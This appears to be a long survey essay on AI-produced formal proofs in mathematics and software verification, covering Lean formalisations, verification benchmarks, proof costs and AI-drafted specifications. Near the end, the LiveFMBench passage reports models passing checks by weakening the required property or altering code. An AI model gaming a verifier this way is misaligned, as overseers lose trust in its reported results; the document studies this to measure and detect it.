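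Buzzard compiled the code himself and ran the standard tool for confirming that it proves the right theorem. In *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, he reports that "it checks out". He thinks we learn "essentially nothing" about mathematics from the proof, since he was already 99.9% sure that the theorem was true. He was impressed that AI could formalise thousands of pages of literature in eleven days. He expects mathematicians to start formalising new research as they produce it, and machines to flag incomplete arguments.

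The proof is hard to work with. In an assessment that Anthropic published with it, Claude reports that about a fifth of the lines in the proof files are verbatim copies of declarations elsewhere in the project. The proof proves several famous theorems only in the special cases it needs. When Anthropic moved the project from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, 19% of the proof files needed individual repairs.

None of this matters if we only want to know whether Fermat was right. It would matter more for software, because programmers keep changing their programs and the proofs have to change with them. An AI that can write a proof this long can presumably repair it too, but somebody has to pay for each repair.

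### A 15,000-page proof with a mistake in it

In mathematics, a group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the indivisible parts from which all finite groups are built. The classification theorem lists them all: three kinds of infinite family and 26 exceptions. The original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. They announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, but it still had a gap, and closing it took another 1,221 pages, published in 2004.

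Axiom released a complete Lean version on 26 October 2026. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom, 2026) reports that dozens of agents wrote 43.1 million lines in 24 days, more than three times the length of the Fermat proof.

People played a larger part in this project than in the Fermat run. Axiom's engineers and mathematicians directed the agents throughout, starting from a blueprint that divided the proof into 108 milestones. The credits list 31 people, eight of them for mathematical contributions. They could not have written 43 million lines in 24 days without AI, but their role makes the project better evidence of what a skilled team can do with AI than of what AI can do alone.

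The old proof contained errors. Most were minor according to Axiom, though Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese news report, counts 34 major departures from sound logic. The most serious error in either account concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which the classification depends on. John Walter published a proof of the theorem in 1986, but Huxiu reports that a key claim in it fails for the group $PSL_2(49)$. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues confirm in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they found a problem in a published argument for the theorem and used a different one.

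The repair needed a new theorem. According to Huxiu, Axiom proved it with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two veterans of the classification, using ideas that Solomon had published in 1976. The Unbalanced Group Theorem was true, but one published argument for it was wrong, and it took about forty years and a machine that checks every step to correct the error.

In November, Axiom formalised the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry of about 7,654 pages. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the result has about 16 million lines. The staff imposed only a loose structure and left the agents to find many of their own tasks. Keeping thousands of definitions consistent with each other was harder than any single proof. This makes the project closer to building a formal model, which also consists largely of definitions that have to fit together.

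### Finding proofs that nobody had

Formalising a known proof is easier in one important way than finding a new one, because the written proof supplies a list of intermediate statements, nearly all of them true. Someone looking for a new proof has to guess those statements, and most guesses don't lead to a proof.

AI can now do this as well. An early case was Fel's conjecture, an open problem in algebra that AxiomProver solved in early 2026. Harvey (2026) reports in *Axiom.AI Just Solved a Math Problem No Human Could Crack* that the system received only a plain-language document explaining the problem, an instruction to "State and prove Fel's conjecture in Lean", and the choice of proof software. So AxiomProver wrote the formal statement as well as the proof.

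In the summer, OpenAI used an internal version of its Astra model to solve ten problems on which mathematicians had made no progress for at least a decade. It published Lean formalisations and put the cost at less than $2,000 per problem. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) points out that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent that much on and failed to solve. If there were ninety, the cost per solution would be ten times higher, which would still be cheap for a problem that experts had been stuck on for a decade.

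On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. According to *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, OpenAI fully formulated its results in Lean.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November with the help of Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function $\zeta(s)$, which is closely connected to how the prime numbers are distributed. It says that if $\zeta(s) = 0$, then either $s$ is one of $-2, -4, -6, \dots$ or the real part of $s$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}$.

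Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean instead of a traditional proof, which he said would be far too long for any human to check. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the non-profit organisation behind Lean ran the code through its checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day. By contrast, a reviewer found a critical gap in Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem two months after he presented it in June 1993, and he needed about a year to fix it.

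The result shows that a team with current AI can find a proof that no one had found in over 160 years, write it out in full and have a machine confirm it. Because Alpöge and Claude worked together, it doesn't show what Claude could have done without a mathematician. Proof checkers have bugs, as the security firm Trail of Bits showed for Lean in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), but Lean's kernel has several independent versions, and the same bug is unlikely to be in all of them.

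Proving things about programs and machines falls somewhere between formalising a known proof and discovering a new one. Usually nobody has written the proof down, but the designer's reasoning can often serve as a guide, as Omohundro suggested for chips, and the proof seldom needs an idea that experts have long failed to find. For the tank, the only real idea was to use 98 instead of 95. An AI that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis probably has the mathematical ability for that sort of problem, though it might still struggle with a large and messy program.

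### The part that mathematicians had already done

Dickson's concession about proofs was right, and AI did not need to be superintelligent to help with them. The Fermat model was about as capable as one that Anthropic sells to the public. It failed to recall standard facts, accepted false lemmas, and could not keep a large project organised without a platform built for the purpose. It produced formal proofs far faster than any person could, but, like a chess program, it was superhuman in only one field.

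The Fermat run is also relevant to Dickson's doubt that AI at the level of human experts would add much. The main obstacle to formalisation was a shortage of expert labour. Mathematicians knew how Wiles's proof worked, but very few had the time and skill to write it in Lean. Dozens of fast agents did the work in eleven days, when people had expected it to take years.

The agents also started with an agreed statement of what they had to prove. Engineers often don't have one, and may have to interview customers to find out what they want. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, and Mathlib already contained a formal version, so a program could confirm that the agents had proved exactly that statement. The Riemann hypothesis is nearly as short.

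Even in mathematics, some statements need more care. To state the classification of finite simple groups, someone has to define the infinite families and the 26 exceptions, and a mistake in any definition could change the theorem. Theorems closer to physics require more of this work. When an OpenAI model proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined, five physicists had to check that the Lean code corresponded to the actual problem, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

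Mathematicians don't need to measure anything either, so we can't use proofs in pure mathematics, however many there are, to determine whether Dickson was right about modelling and specification.

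## Can AI prove that real software is correct?

AI can now prove many small programs correct without help, and in the autumn of 2026 two companies reported AI-written proofs about software that millions of people use. With larger programs, AI often proves most of what the specification requires but gets stuck on the rest. In most of this work, the AI starts with an existing specification, so it has a statement to prove, roughly as it does in mathematics.

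### Twenty person-years for one kernel

The best-documented example of the work needed to verify software by hand is seL4, an operating system kernel, which is the central program that controls memory and keeps other programs from interfering with each other. Its developers used Isabelle, a proof assistant older than Lean, to prove that the C code does only what an abstract specification allows. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, the proof has 200,000 lines. It covers 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C.

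Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, break down the effort as follows. The figures are rough estimates.

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Writing the formal specifications | 0.5 |
| Building general proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Proving that the detailed design meets the abstract specification | 8 |
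| Proving that the C code matches the detailed design | 3 |

All this cost about $3.1 million, or $362 per line of code. That was well below the $1,000 a line that industry expects to pay for a high-security certificate with weaker guarantees, but few programs need such a certificate. With the tools already built, the team expected a similar kernel to take 8 person-years, 6 of them for the proof.

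Dickson considers modelling and specification the hardest parts. For seL4, though, the proofs took more than twenty times as long as the specifications. The two overlapped, since the first stage of the proof led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification. Still, if AI had done all the proving and tool-building without human effort, people would have had to do only 2.7 of the 22.7 person-years of work, or about an eighth.

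### What makes software harder than a theorem

A loop in a program can run any number of times, so a proof can't cover each pass separately. The proof needs an invariant, as it did for the tank. In the first stage of the seL4 proof, 80% of the effort went into invariants.

*Diversifying to Verify* (Yu and Martins, 2026) works through a small example. The program takes two lists of numbers, each sorted from largest to smallest. It should return the largest gap $j - i$ between a position $i$ in the first list and a position $j$ in the second, where $i \le j$ and the number at $i$ is no larger than the number at $j$. For the lists 30, 29, 19, 5 and 25, 25, 25, 25, 25, the answer is 2, because (counting from zero) the 19 is at position 2 and the last 25 is at position 4.

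The program starts at the beginning of both lists. If the number at $i$ is no larger than the number at $j$, it records the gap between the positions if that gap is the best so far, and then moves $j$ forward either way. Otherwise it moves $i$ forward. The code is only a few lines long, but the specification covers every pair of positions and the program compares only some of them, so the proof has to show that the skipped pairs don't matter. For example, the program moves past the 30 because 30 is larger than the current 25. The second list never rises, so 30 is also larger than every later number in it. The verifier doesn't infer this automatically, so someone has to state it as an invariant, along with five others.

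A program can also run out of room to store $x + 1$, whereas in mathematics $x + 1$ is always a number. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much work such details create. One of its programs, 67 lines of Rust, sorts the numbers at even positions in ascending order and those at odd positions in descending order. The AI proved only that the program finishes without an error and returns as many numbers as it received, not that they are sorted. Even so, the proof file has 336 lines, because the program has six loops and the proof must show that every position the program reads exists.

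Proofs also have to be updated when the code changes. Klein and colleagues report that a small optimisation that took a day to write took one person two or three days to verify. Changes that affect the whole system take far more work. When the seL4 team added a new kind of access permission, they altered less than 5% of the code but broke invariants that many other proofs relied on. Repairing the proof took about a person-year.

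A proof can stop working even when nobody has changed the program. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes memory-copying code whose proof no longer passed after seven years because the prover had changed. Ochem knew how to fix it but expected the job to take several days, so he gave it to an AI agent. Ochem says this worked because the code already contained much of the reasoning behind the proof. This is a vendor's anecdote, since Ochem is chief product officer of AdaCore, which sells the verification tools involved. But it is plausible, because repairing a proof of something true is mostly patient trial and error.

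### From textbook algorithms to real code

Researchers have used the seL4 proofs to test AI. The best result with GPT-4 was proofs of 27% of 340 selected theorems. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model, small enough to run locally, that proved 52% of a different set of 660. For each theorem, the model received the definitions and earlier lemmas that the proof relies on, so it didn't have to invent the lemmas or find them among 200,000 lines. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) uses an seL4 theorem about swapping two access permissions to show why two larger general models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, also struggled with such proofs.

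Other tests require the AI to write the program as well. The largest from 2025, a vericoding benchmark by Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, has more than 12,000 tasks, including 7,141 in Lean and 2,334 in Verus, according to Lummis (2026), *GSAI Seminar March 2026*. Models scored over 80% in Dafny and about 40% in Verus. Zhao and colleagues argue that many of these tasks were too easy, and in February 2026 they released a harder benchmark, AlgoVeri, with 77 textbook algorithms.

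The best models did much worse on it. GPT-5.3 Codex solved 43% of the problems in Dafny but only 12% in Verus and 12% in Lean. Gemini 3 Flash solved 40%, 25% and 8%. Error messages helped Gemini nearly triple its success rate in Dafny over 15 rounds of corrections. The models did reasonably well on sorting and simple data structures, but they often failed when a proof depended on a property of a whole structure. For example, a red-black tree stores sorted data in a branching shape that has to stay balanced. It is fairly easy to prove that rearranging a few branches once keeps the data in order, but much harder to prove that a full insertion keeps the entire tree balanced.

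Eight months later, Ganguly and colleagues, most of whom work at Amazon, reported that their system EasyProver had proved or disproved all 77 AlgoVeri problems in Lean. EasyProver uses Claude Fable 5 without extra training. An agent can hand parts of a proof to other agents, each with its own workspace, and the hardest proofs needed more than 300 agents. The result isn't directly comparable with the earlier scores, because EasyProver didn't have to write the programs and disproofs also counted as successes.

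A clearer sign of progress comes from results on NTP4VC, a set of 600 logical formulas of the kind that verification tools generate from industrial code. The general models and specialised provers in the original test had proved at most 3% of them. EasyProver proved 588 and disproved 9. It also solved 669 of 672 past Putnam mathematics problems. In March, Lummis's announcement had described the methods behind AI's best mathematical proofs as not directly applicable to software, but by October a single system was close to the maximum on established tests of both mathematics and software verification.

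Ganguly and colleagues therefore made a harder test, AEGIS. An AI writes Rust solutions to programming puzzles, a tool translates them into Lean, and a second AI writes statements about what the solutions should do. EasyProver had 30 minutes for each of 2,000 statements and proved 1,054, or 52.7%. It proved 67% of the statements about easy puzzles and 38% of those about hard ones. Because an AI wrote the statements, some of the unproved ones may be false, and so impossible to prove.

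One of the unproved statements is that a 66-line program for merge sort, a standard sorting method, always finishes without an error. Programmers have understood merge sort for decades, but this proof is difficult because the program has eight loops and the proof must track several positions in the list at once. EasyProver might well prove it with more time, but the example shows how much routine work software proofs involve.

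Tests on real repairs are more relevant to working programmers. In *SWE-PROOF*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) took 500 reported problems in widely used Python projects and built a formal specification for each repair. In one problem, the plotting library Matplotlib cut off part of some histograms. The specification for its repair requires the plot's frame to contain every point and to touch the outermost point on each side.

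A repair usually calls many existing functions, and verifying them all would be impractical. Ma and colleagues instead assume limits on what each function can do, much as the tank model limits the inflow. They test these assumptions on random inputs but don't prove them. They also have no proof that the verified version of a repair matches the Python code, because the verifier works in a different language. A successful proof is therefore strong evidence that a repair is right, but weaker evidence than a proof about the code that runs.

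Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 85% of the problems unaided and 95% when given a correct formal specification, which eliminated two thirds of the failures. About a quarter of the repairs that passed every test were still flawed, so the specification caught errors that testing missed. When Claude had to write its own specification, it did no better than without one.

Company results are consistent with this. In a press release, Logical Intelligence claims that its prover Aleph scored 94% on VeriSoftBench, a set of 500 proof tasks from open-source verification projects, compared with 69% for Aristotle and 65% for Gemini 3 Pro. But these results all involve single theorems or small repairs, and verifying a program requires proving every part of it.

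### Why proving 87% of the specifications isn't enough

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), released in August, tests whole programs. It uses 43 software repositories (collections of files that make up a program or library), including blockchain protocols, distributed systems and widely used Python libraries. Thirty were ordinary Python code, and people had already verified the other thirteen in Dafny, Verus or Rocq (formerly Coq), another proof assistant. The researchers used AI to translate everything into Lean and reviewed the results by hand.

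The repositories contain 743 functions for the AI to write and 2,705 specifications for them to meet. Most specifications are short. One, from an example about a bank, requires that creating an account that doesn't exist yet gives it a balance of zero. A repository counts as finished only if the AI proves every specification, because any unproved one could hide a bug.

Each agent had 90 minutes per repository. In one version of the test, it wrote both the code and the proofs, and in the other it received working code and wrote only the proofs.

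| Agent | Finished, writing code and proofs | Finished, writing proofs only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, very high effort | 27 of 43 | 25 of 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5, medium effort | 2 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 2 |

No agent finished any of the ten repositories in either version, but the best agent proved 87.3% of all the specifications when it wrote the code itself and 85.8% when it didn't.

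The agent finished 27 repositories because its failures were clustered. Of the 16 it didn't finish, 9 had more than ten specifications left to prove, and only 6 had five or fewer. A repository has about 63 specifications on average. If each had an independent 87.3% chance of being proved, the chance of proving all 63 would be $0.873^{63}$, or about 1 in 5,000, and the agent would have finished almost none of the repositories.

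The clusters form because many specifications depend on the same missing fact. Suppose the bank keeps its accounts in a list. Specifications about closing an account, making a transfer and adding up the balances may all rely on no account appearing twice. To use that fact, the agent has to notice it, state it as an invariant, and prove that every operation preserves it. Until the agent does this, it can't prove any of those specifications, and retrying each one separately won't help.

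In the repositories they finished, the agents had in effect built a small library of reusable lemmas, much as the Fermat agents did. The unfinished repositories lacked this. Across all the agents and both versions of the test, in 80 of the 82 successful runs the agent proved at least one lemma that it used for two or more specifications, and in 65 it used the same lemma for at least five. These supporting lemmas typically made up more than 70% of the proof text.

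Specifications that needed such a library were also the hardest for other agents. For each repository that GPT-5.5 had solved completely, Ye and colleagues took one of its solutions and counted how many layers of lemmas each specification needed. In the other runs, when agents wrote both code and proofs, they proved 84% of the specifications that needed no supporting lemma, but only 51% of those that needed at least four layers.

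An agent that writes its own code can also choose a program that is easier to prove. In five cases, an agent replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler one that met the same specifications. It proved all 250 specifications in those cases, compared with 201 for the original code. Yu and Martins found a similar but smaller effect when they had an AI write four versions of each of 73 programs, using different data structures and either loops or recursion. The best single style worked for 44 programs, while at least one version worked for 49.

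This is Omohundro's advice to design systems so that a proof is possible, applied to code. However, the simpler programs in Vero were slower, and agents seldom simplified their programs to make the proofs easier. They usually settled on a program within the first half of the run and spent the remaining time on proofs, even when they were making no progress.

More time would probably have helped some agents more than others. GPT-5.5 at very high effort had finished 25 of its 27 repositories after 45 minutes, so another hour might have added little. Claude Opus 4.8 was still writing proofs when its time ran out. Neither is among the strongest models any more, and EasyProver's results with Claude Fable 5 suggest that newer agents would do better at individual proofs. Those results are weaker evidence that newer agents would also be better at finding shared invariants, because they come from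 tests of single theorems.

Vero also leaves out most programs whose parts run at the same time, because they were hard to translate into Lean. Operating systems and web servers depend on such code, which is among the hardest to get right because the parts can interact in a huge number of orders. Vero's scores may therefore overstate how well AI can handle those programs, even though they probably understate what current models can do.

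### A verification company tries Claude

Benchmarks supply the statements to be proved, but formalising a research paper also involves writing those statements. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* (2025) describes how an engineer at the formal methods company used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to formalise a 2009 research paper in Lean. The 2009 paper sets out a method for proving properties of programs whose parts run at the same time. The engineer wrote almost no Lean and managed the project by telling Claude which part of the plan to work on next.

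Claude got about halfway through the plan and produced 2,535 lines. Occasionally it finished a large task on its first attempt. More often it went in the right direction but needed at least one correction, and fairly often it kept repeating an approach that didn't work.

The worst errors were rare conceptual mistakes that Lean accepted. Claude would misunderstand a definition, write the misunderstanding into its comments, and later rely on those comments. Finding such a mistake required an expert, and undoing it took a long time. The engineer concluded that doing the project by hand would probably have been faster. But until the year before, someone who wanted to formalise a paper had to learn how or find an interested expert. The engineer thought AI might soon make experts unnecessary.

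A year later, in 2026, Galois was far more confident. Its *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* describes AI as able to automate the hardest and slowest parts of verification. Galois sells verification, so its optimism is weaker evidence than its earlier complaint, which went against its commercial interest.

Galois has also announced projects that could test the claim. In *High Voltage*, it plans to use language models to verify the Linux kernel code that exchanges messages to open a connection in WireGuard, an encrypted networking system. Galois and two partners, including a company that works with seL4, are also preparing a test based on industrial systems. They will keep the questions private so that no model can have memorised the answers. The proofs of well-known systems such as seL4 are public and may be in a model's training data.

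### Proofs about software in use

The most ambitious result so far is a proof about libsignal, the library that handles encryption for the messaging app Signal. A team at Google DeepMind announced it in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that the team used agents based on Gemini 4 Carbon, with a method called AlphaProof Code.

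The proof covers the compiled program, which consists of instructions for an Arm processor. This makes the task harder, because one line of source code can become many instructions, but it also means that nobody has to trust the compiler not to introduce errors. The agents first described in Lean what each instruction does and how memory and Linux processes behave. They and the team then wrote specifications for the encryption, along with 1.2 million lines of Lean about the mathematics behind it. Finally, the agents wrote 5.3 million lines to show that the instructions meet the specifications.

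The agents did nearly all the writing, but specialists ran the project. They decided what the proof should cover, wrote the instructions for the different kinds of agent, and worked on the specifications. During the final stage, the agents flagged about 1% of the code for people to review.

DeepMind has published the proof, so outsiders can recheck it without trusting the company or its model. They would still have to read the specifications and the description of the processor to know what the proof establishes. The proof covers only the library's encryption, so other parts of Signal, such as the code that displays messages, could still have bugs.

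Anthropic and Theorem, a company that verifies software, took the opposite approach and proved much less about many more programs. Many open-source libraries come with fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned these tests into specifications, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Russian-language news report from October 2026. It then proved that 239 entry points in 123 libraries can't crash under stated conditions, and Rocq checked the proofs.

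The work uncovered hundreds of bugs that ordinary testing had missed for years. One bug in an image decoder appears only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, so testing would be very unlikely to find it. Claude also repaired bugs and wrote new proofs for the repaired code. If it can do this reliably, proofs should become easier to maintain as well as to write.

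These guarantees are much weaker than the one for Signal because they rule out crashes but not wrong output. An image decoder that turned every photograph black could still meet them. They cover programs that do one thing at a time on a simulated Linux system with a RISC-V processor, and the same library might behave differently elsewhere. But attackers often exploit crashes of this kind, so a guarantee against them is still useful.

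Both results come from companies describing their own models, while universities produced Vero and AlgoVeri. Outsiders can't easily check how many programs the companies tried without success, or how much work their staff did. Several start-ups hope to go further. One of them, &Truth, is building AI to do in hours or days what takes experts years, as Metz reports in *Cyber Defence*, but it has not yet achieved this.

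### What does a software proof cost now?

In Vero, GPT-5.5 at very high effort typically wrote 65 lines of code and 1,077 lines of proof within 90 minutes. The seL4 team wrote about 10,000 lines of proof per person-year, so one person working at that pace would have needed more than five weeks to write that much proof. The comparison favors the AI because kernel code is harder and some of these runs didn't finish their repositories. Even if it overstates the gain tenfold, the AI did about half a week of a specialist's work within 90 minutes.

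We can also make a rough estimate in dollars. The seL4 proof cost about $2.8 million, or $14 a line at the project's average rates. The Next Web's figure of $300,000 for the 13 million lines of the Fermat proof works out at about 2.3 cents a line, which is about 600 times cheaper. But AI proofs are long. At that rate, the 6.5 million lines of proof about Signal's library would cost about $150,000. If a program as hard as seL4 needed a proof of that length, AI would make the whole proof about 20 times cheaper.

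This leaves out failed attempts, the text the agents read, and salaries. Suppose five specialists spent half a year directing the agents. At seL4's rates, their time would add about $350,000, more than twice the computing bill, and reduce the saving to less than sixfold. These numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that the cost of a large software proof now depends mainly on how much time people still spend on it.

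For small programs with a written specification, the time people spend on a proof can already be close to zero, and the proof costs a modest amount of computing instead of a specialist's wages. For a library, AI probably saves most of the labour, but a team of specialists may still have to direct it and deal with the parts it can't prove. These savings are material help, and they came from models well short of superintelligence. There is least evidence for large systems whose parts run at the same time. A good test would be to verify a new kernel of seL4's size with AI and count the hours people spend on it.

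## Can AI write the specifications?

For small programs, AI can often write specifications as good as an expert's, especially when it has tests to work from, but it is hard to tell which ones are good. A verifier can check a program against its specification, but no formal tool can check the specification against what people wanted. People have to look for mistakes in the AI's draft, so the benefit of AI depends on how many there are and how quickly people can find them.

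### When is a list sorted?

Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, and an AI drafts the specification "the output is in order". A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, since an empty list has no numbers out of order. The obvious fixes still allow other incorrect programs, as the table shows for the input 3, 1, 2.

| The output must be | A wrong output that this allows |
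|---|---|
| in order | the empty list |
| in order and as long as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| in order, as long as the input, and made up of numbers from the input | 1, 1, 1 |
| in order and a rearrangement of the input | none |

A rearrangement contains each number exactly as many times as the input does. With that condition, the specification allows only the correct output for each input.

A draft specification can also be too strict. For example, a plausible draft for a sorting program might require each number in the output to be larger than the one before. This would reject 1, 2, 2, the correct output for the input 2, 1, 2.

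A specification can therefore fail by accepting wrong programs or by rejecting correct ones. Let $S(x, y)$ mean that the specification allows output $y$ for input $x$, and let $W(x, y)$ mean that the user would be happy with that output. The specification is too weak if $S$ holds but $W$ doesn't for some pair, and too strict if $W$ holds but $S$ doesn't for some pair. For a sorting program, "each number is larger than the one before" is too strict because it rejects sorted lists with repeated numbers, and too weak because it accepts the empty list for any input.

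Researchers call a specification without these faults "sound" and "complete", but they disagree on which word goes with which fault. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) calls a specification sound if it never rejects correct behaviour, while *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls it sound if it never accepts wrong behaviour.

A specification that is too weak is usually more dangerous than one that is too strict, because the proof succeeds and nobody has a reason to recheck the specification. People tend to notice that a specification is too strict when a correct program fails to meet it.

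Most specifications also have a precondition, which describes the inputs the program has to handle. For example, a program that searches a sorted list needn't work on an unsorted one. A mistake in the precondition can make a proof worthless. If no input satisfies the precondition, every program meets the specification.

The basic problem is that $W$ exists only in the user's head. Lahiri gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user might want 1, 2, 3, 4, which keeps one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, which drops every number that appeared more than once. An AI can write a perfect specification for either, but it can't tell from the request which one the user meant.

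### How do researchers mark a specification?

Since nobody can compute $W$, researchers need substitutes for it. They can run a program they trust and record its inputs and outputs. A specification that rejects any of these pairs is too strict. To check whether it is too weak, they can introduce a small error into the program and record the outputs that change. A good specification rejects these wrong outputs. This is called mutation testing, and it is only as reliable as the tests and deliberate errors are thorough.

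Researchers can also try to prove that the AI's specification is equivalent to an expert's. A proof covers every input, but failure to find one may only mean that the prover wasn't good enough.

The expert's specification can be wrong too. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of specifications for the Rust verifier Verus, picked out 61 suspicious reference specifications from a set of 762 and found likely defects in 36. One reference lacked a guarantee, and 11 AI specifications had failed to match it. After the researchers restored the guarantee, 10 of the 11 were equivalent to the corrected reference.

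Asking experts to read the specification isn't reliable either. Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists share. It required that every element of the result be in both lists and that no element appear twice. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. An automatic check based on altered outputs found the mistake, which is the same as in the sorting example.

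### How good are the drafts?

The lowest scores come from Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*. They gave six models the descriptions and code of 164 short Python problems and asked for specifications in the proof assistant Rocq. To pass, a specification had to accept about 750 correct outputs on average and reject 10 wrong ones. The share that passed ranged from 1% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 28% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

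These scores measure skill at proving more than skill at specifying. To show that a specification accepted a correct output, Gemini had to prove it in Rocq, and it often couldn't. Even when experts had written and reviewed the specifications, Gemini could prove that they accepted all the correct outputs for only 30% of the problems, so 28% was close to the best score that anyone could expect. The test for wrong outputs may have passed some weak specifications, because Gemini tried to prove that a specification accepted a wrong output only after judging that it did. AI provers have since become much better, so the same specifications would probably score much higher now.

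The models' most common failure was writing Rocq that didn't compile. This happened with 36 of Gemini's 164 specifications and 151 of DeepSeek's. Yang and colleagues found that the specifications that did compile usually described the right behaviour.

*An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) separated the two abilities more directly. VeriFast verifies programs that manage memory by hand, and it needs many hints about how each step changes the memory. The researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o to annotate 303 C functions, then manually compared the pre- and postconditions with the intended behaviour. The AI preserved or strengthened that behaviour in 92% of cases, but VeriFast could verify only 31% of the functions.

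The 92% slightly overstates the AI's ability, because in two thirds of the cases the AI started with formal pre- and postconditions and only had to keep them intact. When it started with a description in English, it preserved or strengthened the behaviour 83% of the time. This figure is also uncertain, because the researchers often disagreed about what the English meant. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.38 before discussing their differences.

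The researchers also repaired a sample of 354 failed attempts and classified 1,652 errors. About 94% of the errors concerned VeriFast's syntax or the hints it needs, and the other 6% were mistakes in logic. So these models, which were already old by 2026, mostly captured what the functions should do but weren't proficient enough with the tool.

Wang and colleagues show that AI-generated files can still have flawed specifications after a verifier accepts them. They collected 13,716 such files for 762 tasks and ran three further checks on those that Verus had accepted. Only 42% passed all three: the specification had to be nontrivial, handle a set of test cases correctly, and be one that Verus could prove equivalent to a reference.

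In one accepted file, the program was supposed to return the shortest list in a collection. The specification required the result to be as short as that list, but didn't require it to come from the collection. If the shortest list contained only the number 3, the program could have returned a list containing only 9 instead and still met the specification.

Some of the other 58% may be fine, because the comparison with the reference included inputs that the program never has to handle, so it could flag harmless differences. The test cases alone rejected 24%. The real share of faulty specifications is therefore probably between 24% and 58%, which is far too high to rely on the verifier's approval alone.

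*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (Faria, Trigo and colleagues, 2026) reports the best results. The AI received 110 Dafny programs, each about 23 lines long, with a comment in English and some tests. It had to add the specification and everything else that Dafny needed for a proof. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 together succeeded for 98% of the programs within eight attempts, needing two on average. At the reported prices, this cost roughly 16 cents a program. The researchers judged 96% of the specifications logically equivalent to those written by experts.

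The tests made it much harder for the AI to pass with an inadequate specification. Dafny checks each test using only the specification, not the program's code. If the specification for a search doesn't guarantee that the program finds a 2 at position 1 of the list 3, 2, 1, 3, the test fails even if the program would have returned the right answer. The AI then sees the failure and tries again. Ordinary tests can't catch a specification that demands too much, so Faria and colleagues added statements that should not be provable from a correct specification. With these, Claude corrected all four specifications that differed from the experts'.

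These were textbook exercises, and the models had probably been trained on many similar specifications. The results still show that AI can draft a specification well when it has code, a clear description, tests and feedback on its errors.

### Feedback helps, but the AI can also change the question

In the VeriFast study, the models had only one attempt and never saw the verifier's error messages. *LiveFMBench* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such messages help. The study gave 15 open-weight models C programs from a set of 630, each with at least one property to prove, and had the models write the annotations the proof required. On the newer and harder programs, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 26% with five separate attempts and 58% with five rounds of corrections.

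The most common errors were in loop invariants, which are closer to proof than to specification, since people had already chosen the property to prove. The proof also fails if a loop invariant is wrong, so the verifier catches the bad ones.

But models sometimes made the task easier by changing it. In one program, every entry of an array had to be 0. A model weakened this requirement to allow some entries to be 1, and the verifier accepted the new version. When Xu and colleagues excluded answers in which the model had altered the code or the required property, the success rates fell by about a fifth. A simple program can detect such changes by comparing the AI's file with the original, but not when the AI wrote the required property itself, because then there is no original to compare it with.

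Some researchers have tried to check those specifications without a person. The simplest method is to ask a model for many versions and choose the most common one. Dai and colleagues give an example where this fails. The program had to find the last position at which a number is smaller than the one before it, and return −1 if there is none. Out of 30 attempts, the most common specification appeared 8 times and was wrong, because it always allowed the program to return −1. The correct one appeared 5 times.

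They instead create two artificial formal languages for each task, with different building blocks, and ask the model to write the specification in both. A solver then accepts the specification only if it can prove that the two versions are equivalent. A mistake that is easy to make in one language is less likely to recur in the other. On a set of competition programming problems, the accepted specifications that allowed all correct outputs rejected 96% of buggy programs, compared with 78% for the best rival method.

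However, the method accepted a specification for only 9% of those problems, and roughly a third to a half of the accepted specifications, depending on the model, still failed some test. The models were small, so larger ones would probably do better. But two versions written by the same model can share a misunderstanding of the request. This may also be why Claude gained nothing from writing its own specifications for Python repairs.

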